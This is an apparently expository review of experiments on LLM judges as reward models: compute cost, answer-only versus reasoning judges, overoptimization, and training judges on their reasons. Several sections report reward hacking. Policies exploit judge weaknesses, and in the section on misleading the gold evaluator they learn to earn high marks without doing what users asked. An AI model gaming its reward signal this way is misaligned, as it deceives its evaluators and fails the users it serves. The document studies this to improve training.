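In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment, using anchors raised the AlpacaEval score by 6.2 points over the scalar model and took 29% more time. The added time understates the added computation. Eight anchors take more than twice as many calls as win counting, yet the run finished sooner, and eight times as many calls for voting added only 1.2 hours. Win counting needs no anchors, so writing them in advance doesn't explain the difference. The judge ran on eight GPUs in parallel with the policy's training, so much of its work didn't lengthen the run. Anchors may also allow the judge to start on a response as soon as the policy finishes it, while win counting has to wait for both members of a pair.

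Generative judges compare less favourably when measured by computation instead of hours. At the earlier estimate of more than 100 scalar judgements per written judgement, 28 written judgements take as much computation as more than 2,800 scalar ones, over 350 times the eight that a scalar model needs. Even a scalar model with 70 billion parameters would use far less. In the experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, enlarging the scalar model from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised AlpacaEval by 2.7 points, and they did not try a larger one. On benchmarks, scalar models have gained little from growing beyond 8 billion parameters, so a generative lead might well survive when both methods use equal computation, which would be straightforward to test.

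Among generative reward models, pointwise judges have the strongest case for their extra compute time. IRPM's judge took 210 seconds per policy training step, compared with 133 for the scalar model and 560 for RM-R1. Training the judge takes 61 hours longer than training the scalar model, but it only has to be done once. Training the reward model and one policy takes 129 hours in total with IRPM and 59 with the scalar model. For ten policies trained with the same reward model, the totals would be 552 hours with IRPM, 401 with the scalar model, and 1,140 with RM-R1.

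## Judges that reason and judges that only answer, as training signals

Online DPO learns directly from a verdict on two responses, so the verdicts don't have to be converted into numbers. Raychev and colleagues used it to test whether a judge should reason before it answers. The judges that reasoned were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size, but the answer-only judges usually trained better policies. One possible explanation is that a judge trained only on whether its verdicts are right can reach right verdicts for bad reasons, which a policy can then exploit.

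### Eight matched settings in creative writing

The main experiment covers only creative writing, and all its models come from the Qwen3 family. The gold evaluator, the 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, labelled about 21,800 further pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues trained smaller judges on those labels, in both formats and in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used each judge to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

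At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the training program dropped any pair whose two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold evaluator compared these stories with one another, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.

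The table gives the rating of the policy trained with the answer-only judge minus that of the policy trained with the thinking judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Policy | Judge | Gap at the peak | Gap in the average of the five best snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
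| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the average gap at the peak was 126 points. At that gap, the gold evaluator would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. The interval for the gap excludes zero in five of the eight settings.

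These intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't show how much retraining the judges and policies would change the results. Each setting has one run per judge type. The settings also share judges, and the 4-billion-parameter pair appears in four of them, so a quirk in either judge would affect half of the table.

Ratings also vary a lot between snapshots. In a related experiment, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average gap in the table. Choosing the peak of each run therefore favours snapshots that rated high by chance. Averaging the five best snapshots reduces this effect, and the answer-only judges are still ahead in seven settings, by 107 points on average.

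### More accurate judges, worse policies

The policies trained with answer-only judges lost an average of 60 points from peak to end, and those trained with thinking judges lost 130. Some loss is normal when the peak is partly luck, but one run shows clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to about 1,970, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

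Training the judges helped at first. Policies with 4 billion parameters peaked at 961 with the trained answer-only judge and 476 with the untrained one. With the thinking judge, the peaks were 803 trained and 542 untrained. By step 460, though, the policy supervised by the untrained thinking judge was ahead of the one supervised by the trained thinking judge, 542 to 501. It had been behind by 163 points ten steps earlier, so neither was clearly better at the end.

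Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge after every 50 steps of its training and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. This test used 40,000 policy prompts instead of the 90,000 in the main experiment, and it compared single runs.

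A short derivation shows how two equally accurate judges can train different policies. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log probability of the truly better story than that of the worse one, relative to the reference policy. If the judge gets the pair wrong, the gradient of the DPO loss changes by

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{wrong} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{right} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

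An error on one pair may therefore barely affect the policy, while an error on another may push it strongly in the wrong direction. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure the gradients.

They also suggest that GRPO may be at fault, because it rewards a thinking judge only for its final verdict, not for its reasoning. The judge could learn reasoning that gives the right answers on its training stories but fails on stories from a policy that keeps changing.

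### Judge size and policy size

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The next table gives the average gold rating of each run's five best snapshots.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

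For the 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one added 163 points. The thinking judge also improved from 4 to 8 billion parameters, but did slightly worse at 14 billion than at 8 billion.

The best place to add parameters depended on the format. With 12 billion parameters in total, the answer-only combination did best with a large policy and a small judge (1,645 against 1,513), while the thinking combination did best with a small policy and a large judge (1,488 against 1,402). A thinking judge also needs more compute than its parameter count suggests, because it has to write out its reasoning for every comparison.

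Larger policies also peaked earlier under a thinking judge. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but these runs can't confirm that.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs. For answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. For thinking judges, the gains were 119 and 116 points. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, and the actual gains were uneven. For example, doubling the answer-only judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters added only 46 points.

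Using a larger judge may only postpone overoptimization. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained answer-only judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on grades from a different gold evaluator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. With larger judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and declined later, but it had fallen for every policy by the end of training. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline at any of the four strengths they tried. Raychev and colleagues' best answer-only runs peaked between steps 420 and 460, so their training may have ended too early to show a similar fall.

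Results also depend on how far training lets the policy move from the reference model. In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further. With an answer-only judge, the gold rating of Raychev and colleagues' policy reached about 378 when $\beta$ was 0.1 and at least 1,122 when it was 0.002, the smallest value they tried. Their main comparison used 0.02. They did not test how thinking judges would do under the looser setting.

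### Objections to the answer-only result

Only the thinking judges were trained with GRPO, so the gap could come from the training method instead of the reasoning.

The gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, which raises another problem. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when a policy starts writing unfamiliar kinds of stories, a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it was built from. The gold evaluator might then rate the policy highly because it shares those preferences with the answer-only judges, not because the stories are well written. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold evaluator with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training, but they have not run that test.

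A small check with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best snapshots of the answer-only and thinking policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 in total. The 95% interval for its overall win rate is 42% to 63%.

Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, but it is well below what the gold ratings predict. Gaps of 135 and 269 points correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, which would give the answer-only policies about 60 wins out of 80. The second judge therefore gave them a much smaller advantage than the gold evaluator did, if any. It is also a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, and it compared each pair in only one order.

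High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak. The gold evaluator compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so no single comparison could reveal the repetition. Policies trained with thinking judges also converged in style, though with fewer duplicate lines in this setting.

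### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

If unsound reasoning is the problem, the soundness of a judge's reasoning should predict the policy's quality better than the accuracy of its verdicts does. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R-Align* after finding that two generative judges had almost identical benchmark accuracy but very different effects in training. The judges were RRM-32B, which was trained to reason, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model.

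Each judge provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The judge compared each policy response with a reference answer from another model, and the reward was 1 if the policy's response won and −1 if it lost. Overly long responses also earned −1. The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

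Lai and colleagues then examined the reasons behind the correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, using human comments where the dataset had them and the correct label where it did not. It then checked whether the judge's own explanation named the factor that decided the comparison. They call a right verdict with wrong reasons spurious correctness and measure it as

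$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{right verdicts with wrong reasons}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on verdicts like this could learn to use bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | S-Corr, RRM-32B | S-Corr, Qwen3-14B |
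|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The judges' accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points, but RRM-32B gives wrong reasons far more often, which fits Lai and colleagues' explanation. But the judges also differ in size, backbone and training, any of which could have affected the policies.

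Training a judge only on its verdicts can reward guessing, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy will be 75%, and a third of its correct verdicts will be guesses. GRPO rewards those guesses as much as the sound judgements. Rewarding only the final answer works better in mathematics, where a problem has so many possible answers that a lucky guess is rare.

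*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* makes this argument and separately measures the problem by comparing judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. Lai and colleagues' measure gives 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset. The problem appears in both studies, but its measured size depends heavily on the reference explanations and on how the researchers match critiques to them.

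### How well sound reasons predict training results

Lai and colleagues also define a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which the judge gives both the right verdict and the right reasons. It equals accuracy times one minus S-Corr. The score is about 31% (0.747 × 0.41) for RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

The judges' fidelity had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the scores of the policies they trained, while their ordinary accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38. Each policy's score is its average on eight tests in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general chat.

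Most of the difference seems to come from RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues list full results for six trained policies, all supervised by versions of Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The correlations calculated from those six alone are different.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, published | Fidelity, published | Accuracy, six Qwen3 judges | Fidelity, six Qwen3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
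| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better on all three sets of pairs, but its lead over accuracy is much smaller. Six points are too few to establish that the lead is real. The published figures therefore mainly show that fidelity identifies a bad judge that accuracy misses, which is useful.

The measure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' explanations against them. Lai and colleagues compared its checks with human ones on 53 of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But Gemini 3 Pro's own results as a judge are suspiciously good. It was right on only 62.7% of the human votes, so it probably got some of them right by luck, yet by this measure only 1.6% of its right verdicts had wrong reasons. It may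 score so well partly because its explanations as a judge resemble its reference explanations.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there can be more than one good reason to prefer one response in a pair. They argue that this matters little in practice because the output of strong models rarely contradicts the reference explanations.

### Training judges on their reasons

Lai and colleagues then trained judges from the same Qwen3 models in two ways. One version received a reward for every correct verdict. The other, R-Align, received it only if the verdict was correct and gpt-oss-120b classified its reasons as matching the reference.

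At 14 billion parameters, verdict-only training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it raised S-Corr from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered S-Corr to 29.2%. At 8 billion parameters, verdict-only training left S-Corr on HelpSteer3 almost unchanged, while R-Align lowered it from 45.8% to 34.6%.

The next table shows how the policies performed on the eight tests, split into five covering mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and three covering general chat.

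| Judge | Five technical tests | Three chat tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

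Training the judges on verdicts alone hardly changed the policies' average scores. Training them on reasons as well raised those averages by 2.1 points over verdict-only training with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger one. Scores rose on both kinds of test, which is encouraging because the technical tests have checkable answers.

But every policy finished below its starting score on the technical tests, so the overall improvement came entirely from chat, where language models do much of the judging. The results also vary between tests. The 8-billion-parameter R-Align lowered the instruction-following score from 32.0 to 26.9, the worst result of the six.

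In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) found similar effects with human reasons. They broke HelpSteer3's human explanations into short, separate points and measured rationale consistency, the share of those points that a judge also makes when it may list five reasons. The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy. The scores barely changed when a different model matched the judges' reasons to the human points.

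They trained their judge with a reward that is zero for a wrong verdict. For a right verdict, the reward depends on how many of the human reasons the judge recovers and how early it lists them. Suppose people gave three reasons and the judge lists four, and its first and third match theirs. The reward is $(1 + 2/3)/3$, or 0.56. If its third and fourth matched instead, the reward would be 0.28. The judge's rationale consistency reached 37%, compared with 25% after verdict-only training, and its accuracy was 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench. Training a policy with this judge improved creative writing on Arena Hard by 7%. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges did poorly on the same kind of task.

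### When the policy misleads the gold evaluator too

Liu, Yu and colleagues appear to contradict Raychev and colleagues, because policies trained with their thinking judges got much higher gold scores than policies trained with their answer-only judges. Liu and Yu's team trained Qwen3 judges to give grades from 0 to 9. Most of the thinking judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, while the others trained only with GRPO. The table reports agreement with the gold evaluator as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

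| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Thinking, GRPO only, 4B | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| Thinking, GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Thinking, imitation then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Thinking, imitation then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

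The two 4-billion-parameter thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator almost equally often, but they had opposite effects on the policies they trained. So the benefit depended on learning from the gold evaluator's own reasoning, not on reasoning alone or on greater agreement. Longer reasoning also helped. Among 8-billion-parameter judges that had imitated that evaluator's reasoning, those that reasoned for about 980 tokens trained better policies than those that reasoned for about 200 or 43.

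The high gold scores were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had learned to write text that earned high marks without doing what users asked. They saw this pattern in more than 100 responses. The gold evaluator kept giving these responses high marks even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against them.

Other judges made the same mistake. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, one of these 8-billion-parameter policies beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Training with a judge that compared responses in pairs led to similar results but took about six times as long.

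One explanation is that the small judge learned the gold evaluator's errors by imitating it. Responses that exploited these errors scored well with both, so the gold score kept rising. The answer-only judges and the GRPO-only judges presumably made different errors from the gold evaluator, so the gold score fell as responses exploited them.

This would also explain why the two studies disagree. In both, the judges most like the gold evaluator trained the policies it rated highest. Raychev and colleagues used a gold evaluator that answers without reasoning, and answer-only judges did best. Liu, Yu and colleagues used one that reasons, and the best results came from thinking judges that had copied its reasoning. Neither study shows which judge would train the policy that people prefer.

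### Reasoning, or reasoning that nobody checked

The evidence so far suggests that the problem is unchecked reasoning more than reasoning itself. Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse, and two teams improved policies by training on reasons. Lai and colleagues also found that models usually gave better reasons when they could think first. On HelpSteer3, thinking first lowered S-Corr (lower is better) from 44.8% to 34.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, and its score rose from 24.9% to 29.5%.

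But the evidence lacks a comparison between judges with checked reasons and answer-only judges trained on the same data, which would settle the question. Lai and colleagues compared judges with checked and unchecked reasons but included no such answer-only judge. Raychev and colleagues compared answer-only judges with thinking judges whose reasons were unchecked. Checked reasoning may therefore beat unchecked reasoning and still do no better than a bare verdict, which takes far less compute. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments on ranking, removing the judge's reasoning changed the policy's AlpacaEval result by no more than a point.

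An experiment to separate these possibilities would need four judges with the same backbone and preference data:

- an answer-only judge trained by supervised fine-tuning
- an answer-only judge trained with GRPO, which can reward it for sampling the right label
- a thinking judge trained with GRPO on its verdicts
- a thinking judge trained with GRPO on its verdicts and its reasons

| Cause of the thinking judges' poor results | What the experiment should show |
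|---|---|
| Reasoning itself | Both answer-only judges train better policies than both thinking judges |
| Unchecked reasoning | The judge trained on its reasons matches or beats the answer-only judges, and the other thinking judge trails |
| Training with GRPO | The answer-only judge trained with GRPO does worse than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning |

There could be more than one cause, so the results might not match any single row. Each judge would need to train several policies, since Raychev and colleagues' ratings sometimes moved by more than 100 points in ten steps. Training should also continue well past the peak.

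People should write the reference reasons, because reasons from the gold evaluator could pass on its blind spots. People should also compare the final policies' responses, and learned evaluators of both formats should do the same to show how much the choice of evaluator affects the ranking. Creative writing would be a useful place to start, because that is where Raychev and colleagues found their reversal and where Wang, Liu and colleagues found their gain from training on reasons. A second set of runs on mathematics would show whether reasoning helps more when a judge can work out the answer.
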